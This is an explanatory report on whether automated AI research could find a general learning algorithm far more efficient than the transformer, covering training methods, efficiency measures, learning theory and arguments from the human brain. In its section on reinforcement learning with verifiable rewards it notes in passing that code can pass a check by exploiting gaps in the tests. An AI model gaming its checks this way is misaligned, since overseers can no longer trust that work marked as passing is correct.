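# Whether automated AI research could find a more efficient algorithm for general intelligence than the transformer

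## The question and the background it needs

The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, underlies the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots and coding agents such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers have made these systems stronger largely by training them with more computation and data. Researchers disagree about how far this approach can go. Some expect it to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains, once transformers learn from their own work as well as from human text. Others think that a much simpler and more efficient way of learning remains undiscovered and will overtake the transformer once it is found. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, so a transformer could make that discovery.

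The question is whether automated AI research could find an algorithm for general intelligence far more efficient than the transformer, and whether it would do so before transformers themselves reach superintelligence.

### How a large language model is made

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions that use adjustable values, called weights or parameters. In an LLM, the input numbers represent tokens, which are pieces of text about a word long or shorter. The output numbers give a probability for every token that might come next.

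Many earlier networks for text were recurrent, meaning they processed one token at a time and carried a running summary forward. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which drops recurrence and relies on attention, in which each position in a text draws directly on the others. In the sentence "Mira gave her brother the keys because he was driving", the network computes a score for each word before "he", converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes information from those words into "he" in those proportions. If "brother", "Mira" and "keys" were the only candidates and scored 2, 1 and 0, the standard formula (raise *e* to each score and divide by the total) would give them 67%, 24% and 9%. A second step then processes each position separately, and the next layer repeats both steps on the result. The scores depend on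 the network's weights, which training sets.

A transformer can process all the positions of a training text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. On a standard test of English-to-German translation, Vaswani and colleagues' transformer beat the best earlier results by more than 2 BLEU points (a measure of overlap with human translations) and took significantly less time to train. So when it was introduced, the transformer was itself a more efficient algorithm that displaced an established one.

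The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the network starts from random weights and learns to predict text. Suppose a training text contains "water boils at a hundred degrees", and after "hundred" the network gives "degrees" a probability of 2%. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 3.9. Gradient descent computes which direction of change in each weight would lower the penalty, and shifts each weight slightly that way. The probability might rise to 3% and the penalty fall to 3.5. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, and to predict them well the network must have learned grammar, many facts and some ways of reasoning.

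Further training turns the text predictor into something useful. At first this mostly meant that people rated answers and developers trained the LLM towards the ones people liked. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant in which an automatic check takes the place of the rating. Say the task is 17 × 24. The LLM generates eight worked solutions, three of them end in 408, and the checker rewards those three. Training then makes the steps in the rewarded solutions more probable. In symbols, the aim is

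$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\,\big]$$

where *x* is the task, *y* the generated answer and *v* the reward from the checker. The KL term measures how far the model in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, has drifted from the model it started as, π<sub>ref</sub>, and β sets the price of drifting.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs tasks that a program can mark. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with unit tests, formal proofs, factual questions with a database to consult, and games. Even on these tasks, a wrong answer can pass the check, for instance when code exploits a gap in the tests. An article in the news outlet Transformer, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, credits RLVR with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer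 use, but adds that most of what LLMs know still comes from pretraining.

When training ends, the developer freezes an LLM's weights. The model can still use information in its current input (in-context learning), but that information lasts only if an external store keeps it or the developer trains the model again.

### Algorithm, trained model, paradigm

People use "the model" to mean either a learning algorithm or the trained model it produces. The learning algorithm is the procedure, including the network design and the update rule, that turns data or experience into a trained model. The trained model is the resulting weights. A basic transformer and its training loop can be written in a few hundred lines of code, while the largest model in Google's open Gemma 4 family has 31 billion parameters (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*). The claim that general intelligence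 has a simple algorithm is about the learning algorithm, and is compatible with the trained model being very large.

The same distinction clarifies what it would mean for an LLM to discover a better algorithm. The LLM would write code for a new procedure, but would not itself have to change. A person or another AI system would run that code from random starting weights, producing a different trained model that might have nothing in common with the LLM that wrote the code. In learning by doing, by contrast, a system makes lasting improvements from its own experience at tasks but keeps the old algorithm.

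Changes to learning algorithms also vary greatly in size. A paradigm is a family of AI methods that share a learning algorithm, and much progress happens within one. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander lists the landmarks leading to modern LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human ratings in 2022, and, in 2024, models that generate a chain of reasoning before they answer. He arranges these as an evolutionary tree and asks which common ancestor a future general AI would share with today's LLMs. This is a better question than whether AI "needs a new paradigm", because people who agree on that phrase mean quite different things by it. On Alexander's account, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the first general AI may come from within deep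 learning but outside LLMs, while the critic Gary Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a branch that splits off earlier in the tree, based on an undiscovered and fairly simple algorithm of the kind he thinks the human brain runs.

By this standard, RLVR and chains of reasoning are improvements within the paradigm, however much they have added, because both still use the transformer and gradient descent. But the boundary isn't sharp. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, has founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn by trial and error, with no human data to imitate. Such a system could use many attention layers and still be made in a fundamentally different way from LLMs.

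### The argument and its rival

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, from proposing ideas to running and judging experiments. It exists today in part: Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) puts automation at some components of AI research and development, with humans still involved and no significant acceleration from end to end. The argument that such research will make the transformer obsolete has this form:

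1. A far more efficient algorithm for general intelligence exists.
2. AI systems doing AI research can find it.
3. They will find it before transformer-based systems reach superintelligence.
4. So transformers are a step on the way, and not the form that superintelligence takes.

Someone can accept the first premise without accepting the second. Byrnes is confident of the first and arrives at something close to the conclusion, but he expects humans to make the discovery, with LLMs helping only as other research tools do, such as Google and the programming library PyTorch. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told the publication Transformer that a scaled-up LLM might invent the missing method of continual learning "because it's a researcher". He doubts that this will happen soon, because he thinks LLMs will find it too hard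 to move beyond the current paradigm. If he and Byrnes are right, the second premise is false, at least for now, but the conclusion could still come true through human research.

The second and third premises are also in tension. An AI system that is too weak will find nothing, but one strong enough to overturn its own field may already be close to superintelligent, in which case transformers have more or less reached superintelligence without the new algorithm. The argument therefore works only if there is a range of capability in which transformer-based systems can make the discovery but are still well short of superintelligence. That range may hardly exist if the discovery takes the sort of originality that would transform every other field too, but it could be wide if the discovery mostly takes a very large number of cheap experiments and a careful reading of the results.

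Once an algorithm is found, somebody still has to develop it and train a superintelligence with it, so the discovery must come early enough to leave time for that. Byrnes allows at most two years, and possibly no time, between the point where the new paradigm still looks irrelevant and superintelligence. Someone who expects the engineering to take a decade would need the discovery to come much earlier for premise 3 to support the conclusion.

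It is worth keeping the arithmetic of such arguments in mind. A person who gives the first premise 70%, the second 70% if the first is true, and the third 70% if both are true, should give all three together about 34%. (The figures are invented, and the human route would add something to the conclusion's own probability.)

The rival view is that transformers that learn by doing will reach general intelligence themselves. RLVR is already a limited form of such learning, since the LLM improves from its own attempts and the improvement stays in its weights. Much of the case for this view is that scaling has kept working, and Transformer finds little hard evidence that it will stop soon. Alexander adds that as long as more computation reliably produces a better LLM, the leading developers don't need a new paradigm and have little reason to risk money on one. Byrnes, who opposes this view, guesses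 that more than 95% of the people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as being on a continuous path to superintelligence. This is his impression, not a survey result, but it suggests that the rival view is the default.

Several people who built the current methods are less sure. LeCun said before he left Meta that scaling LLMs alone will not produce human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described the years since 2025 as a return to "the age of research". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. None of these statements quite amounts to premise 1, because a missing big idea might be a better memory for transformers, which would be consistent with the rival view.

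Both views could also be true, one after the other. Transformer-based systems might reach superintelligence by learning from their own work, then find a far more efficient algorithm and train their successors with it. In that case the first two premises hold and the third fails. Because only the first superintelligence would be a transformer, anyone asserting the conclusion has to say whether they mean that one or the later ones, and premise 3 only makes sense as a claim about the first superintelligence.

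### What counts as transformer-based

The rival view is stronger the more broadly "transformer" is defined, and the word now covers much more than the 2017 design. It also applies to systems other than language models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, for example, describes a system that generates video as transformer-based.

The most common variation on the transformer is the mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, every token passes through all the weights of a layer. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of the layer into many sub-networks, the experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* describes a version of Gemma 4 that has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only about 3.8 billion for any one token. Each mixture-of-experts layer uses eight of its 128 experts for a token,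 plus one expert that all tokens share. This version scores 82.6 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against 85.2 for the dense model with 31 billion parameters. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, it scores 77.1 against 80.0. It therefore uses roughly an eighth as many active parameters and scores less than three points lower on each test, although the computer still has to store all the experts. This large saving is plainly an improvement within the transformer paradigm.

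Hybrids replace some attention layers with layers of another type to reduce computation. Full attention compares every token with every other, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. A recurrent layer instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the preceding text, so its computation grows only in proportion to the text's length. RecurrentGemma, an open model listed on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, combines recurrent layers with attention over a limited stretch of text. Other systems give the transformer a memory outside its weights, such as a file of notes or a searchable store, that it can write to and consult later.

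All of these keep attention and gradient descent, and all count as transformer-based. This broad definition makes the rival view more likely to prove correct, because a superintelligence with expert layers, some recurrence and a large memory would fairly count as support for it. A network without attention, pretrained on text in the usual way, would not count as transformer-based. But it would satisfy premise 1 only if it were also far more efficient, and changing the layer type would not necessarily make it so.

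Outsiders can settle questions about the architecture of open models, because anyone can inspect the weights. Leading developers publish little about the architecture of their closed models, as Google DeepMind's documents show. *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) identifies the model as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer and explains the term in a sentence, but doesn't give the number of parameters or experts. *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) refers readers to the Pro card for the smaller model's architecture, and *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* refers them to the 3 Flash card. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) credits that model with "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation", which could mean a new kind of layer or a new training step. *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, published a month later, names 3.7 Flash as the basis of the new model. In a post on the flagship Gemini 4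 Argon, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi counts 14 pages in the model card and 217 in the safety report, and summarizes the card's account of training as the usual data sources and "typical method types".

It is therefore reasonable to infer that the strongest closed systems of late 2026 are transformers in the broad sense, and Gemini 3 Pro is documented to be one. It is much harder to tell how far they have moved from the 2017 design. Noam Shazeer, one of that design's inventors, has left Google to lead architecture research at OpenAI, as Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator* reports. The publication *Transformer* takes the move as a sign that the design is less certain to last than it once seemed. The evidence is weak, since a group that studies architecture may just as well produce better transformers. But if OpenAI or a competitor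 replaced the transformer inside a closed model, the public might not learn of it for some time.

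## What "simpler" and "more efficient" mean for a learning algorithm

People who expect something to replace the transformer usually say the replacement will be simpler, more efficient, or both. These are separate claims, and the transformer is already very simple.

### How short the transformer already is

Computer scientists measure simplicity by description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x*, written K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* in some fixed programming language. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list itself can output them. Switching to another language changes K(*x*) by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages.

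By this measure the transformer's learning algorithm is tiny. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* trains and runs a small GPT-style transformer in 200 lines of plain Python, with no outside libraries. The file contains the tokenizer, the code that computes gradients, the network, the optimizer and the training loop. "Everything else is just efficiency," Karpathy writes. His *nanochat*, a system that people can chat with, is longer but still only about 8,000 lines, or perhaps 300 kilobytes of text, and covers every step from the tokenizer to the chat website (Willison, 2025). The weights of the largest Gemma 4 model, at two bytes each, take up 62 gigabytes, roughly 200,000 times as much.

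The size of the file overstates the complexity of the weights, though. Anyone with the code, the training text and the random starting values can rerun the training and get the same weights, provided the hardware adds no randomness. So the shortest description of the weights is at most about as long as those three combined, and since the code is short, nearly all the information in an LLM comes from its data. A better learning algorithm wouldn't much change this, because a system that can give the melting points of ten thousand compounds has to store them somewhere, however it learned them.

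It is therefore unclear what "simpler" adds to "more efficient", since cutting *microgpt* from 200 lines to 100 would save no compute. A more interesting meaning of "simpler" is that one procedure would replace several. Developers now train an LLM in several stages, each with its own data and objective, and then stop training it. A simpler algorithm might use a single rule throughout and keep using it after release. Byrnes's hypothesis that intelligence has a simple core requires only an algorithm short enough for somebody to find, which could be longer than *microgpt*. The algorithm's length affects whether automated research could discover it, but the claim that it would overtake the transformer depends on its efficiency.

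### Compute, data and running cost

"Efficient" can refer to three measures. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a method needs to reach a given level of skill. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience it needs to reach that level. Inference compute is the number of operations the trained model uses for each answer. For an ordinary dense transformer, training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats. Running the model takes about 2*N* operations per token.

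A method can do very well on one of these measures and badly on the other two. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer of 1.8 billion parameters on only 100 million tokens of web text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text under ordinary training, with rapidly diminishing returns after that. q0 makes up to 960 passes. It periodically raises the learning rate to push the model towards a different solution, then lowers it and saves a snapshot. After a warm-up period, each new snapshot also learns to imitate the one before it. At the end, q0 takes a weighted average of many snapshots' predictions, with the weights fitted on text that none of the snapshots trained on. The result matches what a standard recipe achieves with about 12.9 times as much text.

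Training and running q0 both take much more computation. By the 6*ND* rule, 960 passes take about 10<sup>21</sup> operations, not counting the extra work of imitation. A single pass over 12.9 times as much text with a model of the same size would take about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup>, or about 74 times fewer. When q0 runs, every snapshot in the average has to process the input. The best version with 256 passes averages 128 snapshots, so each token takes 128 times as much computation as it would with one snapshot, although Mandal and colleagues report that 16 snapshots do only slightly worse.

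Developers can reduce the compute needed to run several models together by distillation, which means training one model to imitate their combined output. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues distilled eight models into one of 300 million parameters and kept 83% of the benefit of combining them. They justify using extra compute to learn more from limited data on the grounds that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%.

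Commercial developers often make a different trade, using extra compute in training to get a model that needs less compute to run. A well-known scaling rule, called Chinchilla after a DeepMind model, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Kim and colleagues note that developers who want models that need less compute to run use as many as 2,000. Such a model is smaller than the Chinchilla rule recommends for its training compute, but it uses less compute for each answer. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that "compute-optimal" usually refers only to training compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) also counts the compute used for repeated attempts at each question, and finds that small models with very long training are then the better choice.

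Which of two algorithms is more efficient can depend on whether compute or training data is scarce. Most LLMs are autoregressive, meaning they predict the next token from the previous ones. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that autoregressive models do better near the compute-optimal point, while diffusion models do better after many passes over a limited amount of text. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces most of the diffusion models' advantage to the random hiding of input tokens, and finds that autoregressive models do as well or better when trained with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network or its input) and a stronger penalty on large weights. Any claimed successor to the transformer should therefore be compared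 with a transformer that already uses the successor's best techniques.

Calling an algorithm "far more efficient than the transformer" is incomplete without specifying the resource, such as data or compute. An algorithm that needed a hundredth of the data and a hundred times the compute would be of little use for learning from web text while text is plentiful, but it could be very valuable for learning a job from a few weeks of experience. Comparisons between LLMs and people are usually about data efficiency.

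### Compute-equivalent gain and scale

A standard way to compare methods on training compute is the compute-equivalent gain, which measures how many times as much training compute the old method would need to do as well as the new one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues used it to compare very different improvements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) explains that an innovation has a gain of 2 if it halves the compute needed for a given result.

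A single number is enough only if the gain is the same at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat it as a function of compute. Suppose that, in suitable units, the old method needs C<sup>1.2</sup> to match what the new method does with C. The gain is then C<sup>1.2</sup> divided by C, or C<sup>0.2</sup>:

| New method's compute | Old method's compute for the same result | Compute-equivalent gain |
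|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | about 4,000 | about 4 |
| 1,000,000 | about 16 million | about 16 |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 63 billion | about 63 |

This is a scale-dependent improvement, because its gain grows as developers use more compute. (Gundlach and colleagues index the gain by the old method's budget, not the new one's. On that convention the gain in this example is 10 at a budget of 1,000,000, because the new method needs only 100,000.)

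The exponent comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. A common form is

$$L - L_{\min} = A \cdot C^{-\alpha}$$

where *L* is the error, *L*<sub>min</sub> is the part that no model can remove, and *A* and α are fitted numbers. If two methods have the same *L*<sub>min</sub> but different values of α, the old method's compute grows as the new method's compute to the power α<sub>new</sub>/α<sub>old</sub>. Values of 0.06 and 0.05 would give the 1.2 of the example. For small transformers and LSTMs, the leading recurrent networks before 2017, Gundlach and colleagues fitted 0.093 and 0.067, a ratio of about 1.4. If both methods have the same α, their gain is constant. On a graph of capability against compute (with compute on a logarithmic scale), a constant gain shifts the line sideways and a scale-dependent one makes it steeper, as the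 research organisation Epoch AI explains.

In the top row of the table, at a thousandth of the break-even scale, the new method needs four times as much compute as the old one, so a researcher who tested it only at that scale would reject it. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that more compute per experiment makes such improvements easier to notice, because at today's scale even a badly built transformer would plainly beat an LSTM. An automated research system may therefore run a million tiny experiments and miss an improvement that a hundred large ones would reveal.

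Scale dependence also makes it easy to overcount discoveries. If a company adopts the new method and then raises its budget from 1,000 to 1,000,000, its measured gain over the old method rises from 4 to 16, even though nobody has invented anything in the meantime. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the apparent rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. For this report's question, the reference has to be the best current transformer, with its expert layers and other refinements, because a large gain over the 2017 design might be no gain over the systems now in use.

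Sometimes the compute-equivalent gain is infinite. Kim and colleagues restricted models to 200 million tokens and estimated that, with well-tuned settings, the error of a single model approaches 3.43 as its size grows without limit. Averaging three smaller models gave an error below 3.43. By their extrapolation, no single model of that kind could match this result on the same data, however large it was. Claims that transformers can never learn some skill also imply an infinite gain. They are much stronger than claims of a large gain, and harder to support, because a developer may be able to remove the limit by adding data or changing the training.

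### What theory permits

The mathematics of ideal learning shows that a short algorithm can be extremely general if cost doesn't matter. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which dates from the 1960s, considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and gives each program *p* a weight of 2<sup>−|p|</sup>, where |*p*| is its length in bits. The total weight for a sequence *x* is

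$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where *U* is a universal computer. The predicted probability of each possible next symbol is in proportion to the weight of the sequence with that symbol added. Suppose the data are 010101, a 10-bit program prints "01" forever, and a 20-bit program prints 010101 and then only ones. The 10-bit program gets 2<sup>10</sup>, or about a thousand, times as much weight, so the method strongly expects a 0 next.

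Solomonoff induction learns to predict any computable sequence from very little data, but no computer can carry it out, because that would require knowing which of infinitely many programs will ever print another symbol. Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends it from prediction to action. The agent weights every computable environment much as Solomonoff induction weights programs, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI's definition fits on one line, but it is also uncomputable. Both methods come close to the limit of sample efficiency but need infinite compute. Mandal and colleagues cite Solomonoff's theory as the inspiration for q0, which takes a small step in that direction by exploring many models of the same data and averaging them.

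The preference for short programs is a choice. Hutter and Shane Legg used it to define universal intelligence as an agent's average performance over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. If the objection is right, an agent could score highly by this definition and still do badly in the environments people care about.

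Levin search, which Leonid Levin introduced in 1973, can run on a real computer and applies to problems whose solutions a program can check. It runs all programs in parallel, giving each program *p* a share of the time proportional to 2<sup>−|p|</sup>, where |p| is its length in bits, until one produces a solution that passes the check. If the best program is *l* bits long and needs *t* steps, the search takes about 2<sup>l</sup> × *t* steps. Theorists call the method optimal up to a constant because the factor 2<sup>l</sup> doesn't grow with the size of the problem. But for a learning algorithm that compresses to 3,000 bytes, roughly what one might expect of a file like *microgpt*, the constant would be 2<sup>24,000</sup>, a number with more than 7,000 digits. Blind search would never have found the transformer. The people who found it started from networks that already worked and knew a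 good deal about why, and an automated researcher would need similar guidance.

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a short algorithm that computers can run could come close to Solomonoff's generality. He counted a predictor as learning a sequence if, from some point on, it predicts every next symbol correctly, however much time and data it needs to get there. He proved that any predictor that can learn all sequences of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*.

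For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of the one predicted, so the predictor gets every symbol wrong. The program for this sequence contains only the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. A 10,000-bit predictor therefore fails on some sequence whose program is only slightly longer than 10,000 bits, and only a more complex predictor can learn all sequences of that complexity.

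This doesn't refute the idea of a simple core of intelligence. The theorem also applies to the transformer's learning algorithm, which takes only a few hundred lines of code and has still learned to write software and prove theorems. A general learner doesn't have to learn every sequence of a given complexity, only those that the world produces, and there is no reason to expect those to be built to defeat it. Legg's paper also shows that one fixed, short predictor can learn every sequence whose *n*th symbol takes fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> steps to compute. By the 300th symbol, that limit is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so it excludes practically nothing that a physical process could generate.

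This predictor needs a lot of compute because, to predict the symbol after the *n*th, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2<sup>n+1</sup> steps each. With *n* = 100, that comes to about 10<sup>60</sup> steps for one symbol, compared with 10<sup>21</sup> operations for the whole of q0's training. Even with a limit on computing time, a predictor can't be short, fast and fully general, because Legg's proof still applies. Flipping the output of a fast predictor takes little compute, so there is always a sequence that is nearly as quick to compute and that the predictor fails to predict.

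Above a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, no consistent formal system can prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences up to that complexity, even though such predictors exist. Legg therefore expected the development of very general predictors to become "mainly an experimental endeavour" at some point. Mathematicians can still prove narrower results about an algorithm, such as how fast it learns one class of problems. But an AI system that excelled at proofs would probably still have to run experiments to find a better general learner, and experiments require compute.

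Critics of general learning algorithms also cite the no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert's version holds that all learners do equally well on unseen cases, on average, across all possible problems. Suppose there are four inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, and a learner has seen three of the labels. Two labelings fit what it has seen, one with a 0 for the fourth input and one with a 1, so any rule for guessing the fourth label is right half the time on average. A related theorem is that every learner fails on some task on which another learner succeeds.

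*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that the theorem's weak point is that it averages over all datasets as if they were equally likely. This amounts to assuming that the data are noise, because almost all possible datasets are incompressible. At most about one string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Real data compress well, and the paper shows that neural networks can compress them, even outside the field they were designed for. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and found that networks designed for vision still generalized. Language models also assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complex ones, even with random, untrained weights.

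A standard bound makes the link between simplicity and data explicit. If a trained model compresses to K bits and has seen *n* independent examples, then with probability 1 − δ

$$\text{error on new cases} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With a million examples and δ = 5%, a model that compresses to 1,000 bits can do at most about 2 percentage points worse on new cases than in training. For a model that needs 100,000 bits, the limit is about 19 points. K in this formula is the complexity of what the algorithm has learned, not of the algorithm itself. A learning algorithm could therefore need less data than the transformer without being shorter itself, by finding shorter explanations of the same observations.

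No-free-lunch theorems thus leave room for a far better general algorithm, but the shared structure of real data doesn't prove that one exists. That structure also helps explain why transformers work so broadly, and they may already exploit much of it. No known theorem gives the minimum compute needed for general intelligence, so the mathematics is consistent with a possible gain of 2 or of a million. The size of the gain is an empirical question that depends on how much structure transformers miss and another algorithm could find with little compute. The most direct evidence would be a physical system that already learns with far fewer resources than a transformer needs, and the human brain is the obvious candidate.

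## The human brain as evidence that a more efficient algorithm exists

Steven Byrnes draws his confidence in a simple core of intelligence mostly from the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the human brain. Laid out as premises, his argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025) goes like this:

1. The cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm, repeated across the whole sheet and starting from random connections.
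2. The design of the entire brain fits in the human genome, which is small.
3. Not much evolution happened between chimpanzee-like ancestors and humans.
4. Without modification, the same design went on to invent farming, science, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple learning algorithm can produce general intelligence, because the one in the human brain already does. In his view, LLM developers use enormous amounts of compute and engineering to make up for not having such an algorithm. A person gets better at operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without a research project to adapt the brain to the robot. Byrnes expects a single future AI design to be just as general.

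Almost everyone agrees that the brain is a physical system that learns, but people disagree about whether its algorithm is simple, whether it differs much from what transformers already do, and whether a computer could run it without much compute.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each takes one of four values, or 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits (775 megabytes). (The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives 3 gigabytes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), roughly the size of a file that uses one byte per letter.) The adult brain has around 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. That is about 16,000 synapses for every bit of genome, so the genome can't specify the strength of each one. It can only hold rules for growing a brain and for changing its synapses with experience.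 In AI terms, the genome contains the learning algorithm and the adult brain is the trained model.

A common objection is that evolution was the brain's pretraining, so it's unfair to compare a child with an LLM that starts from random weights. Patel answers that frontier models take up terabytes and the genome has no room for anything like pretrained weights. He thinks evolution supplied something closer to good settings for the learning algorithm and good loss functions (the quantities a learner tries to reduce). He credits Adam Marblestone with the view that the loss functions mattered more.

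A small amount of well-chosen prior information can still greatly reduce the experience a learner needs. A foal walks within hours of birth, so genomes can encode some working skills. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (June 2026), the most detailed critique of the argument from human learning, rests much of its case on priors. It cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognize ladders, spikes or keys. Completion time rose from under 2 minutes to more than 20, and the players' exploration became close to random. The experiment shows how much people rely on what they already know. But nobody is born knowing that keys open doors, so the players must have acquired much of this knowledge during their own lives.

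Innate rewards are a better candidate for what the genome adds. Curiosity, for example, makes an animal seek out experiences it can learn from. Agent57, a game-playing system with a built-in reward for novelty, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of a well-known Atari test, including some where ordinary reinforcement learning fails because points are so rare. Some of evolution's contribution may therefore be short enough for programmers to write by hand. According to the critique, other inherited drives would probably be hard to reproduce, since natural selection tuned them over hundreds of millions of years.

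The genome's size is weaker evidence that the brain's learning algorithm is simple than it first appears. A limit of 775 megabytes leaves room for an algorithm some 2,600 times as long as Karpathy's complete chat system, *nanochat*. Byrnes points out that the genome's roughly 25,000 genes also have to specify hair follicles and everything else in the body, and Patel notes that only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins. But that protein-coding part is still 8 to 16 megabytes, and it excludes the sequences that control when genes switch on. The genome's size shows that the brain's learning algorithm is tiny compared with what the brain learns, but not that it is shorter than the transformer's, and it could still consist of thousands of separate tricks.

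Development complicates the count a little further, because the genome is a program for a living cell to run, and much of the result depends on the cell's chemistry. A programmer who rewrote the brain's algorithm in Python would also have to describe whichever parts of that chemistry affect learning. That description is the translator from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, and nobody knows how long it would be.

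### From apes to rockets

The human and chimpanzee lines separated six or seven million years ago, and the human brain is now about three times as large. That is few generations for general intelligence to evolve from nothing, so apes more likely already had most of the algorithm. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that even rat brains may contain all the fundamental insights. On this account, a larger brain required a lot of new genetic code just to supply it with blood and protect it from cancer, whereas an AI researcher can scale up a model by changing one number and buying more GPUs.

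The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and otherwise differs only modestly, yet only humans can build telescopes. This supports the idea that the brain's algorithm is simple, but it also supports people who expect scaling to be enough. If the brain's algorithm can cross such a threshold by growing, a transformer might too, and we can't tell from the evolution of apes which algorithms have this property.

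The fourth premise also leaves out culture. What a person can do in one lifetime depends heavily on what earlier people taught or wrote down. People with modern brains lived for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone did what we would call science. Even farming built on earlier practices, because foragers had long burned land and encouraged useful plants.

Culture doesn't explain the difference between people and LLMs, though, because LLMs get far more of it. A frontier model has trained on more books than any scholar could read. Byrnes also points to cases in which children built culture that nobody had given them, such as the deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. A commenter replied with a 2017 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel, in which simulated agents that had to cooperate developed a simple language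 without any human text. Byrnes answered that those agents have practically nothing in common with LLMs, because they didn't learn by imitating people. That seems right, so the experiment is evidence that today's machine learning can produce new language by methods other than pretraining on text.

### Whether the cortex is the right place to look

The cortex contains roughly 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers that have their own types of neurons and patterns of connection. This repetition is the main reason to think the cortex runs one algorithm. Cortical areas can also change function. In people blind from birth, areas that would normally process sight respond to touch and speech. Byrnes says there are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and that the simulations supporting some of them are toy models. He doesn't need the cortex to be uniform, because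 he can argue instead that the whole brain's design fits in the genome.

Some of the strongest objections come from people who commented on his post. One said that the brain seems far more complex than an LLM. Another argued that evolution works by small local changes that must each be useful when they appear, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separate innovations. He used 20 as an example and noted that the genome has plenty of room for that many. A third replied that engineers may not copy the parts in the order they evolved. A modern steam engine developed step by step from cruder engines, but someone copying it piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place.

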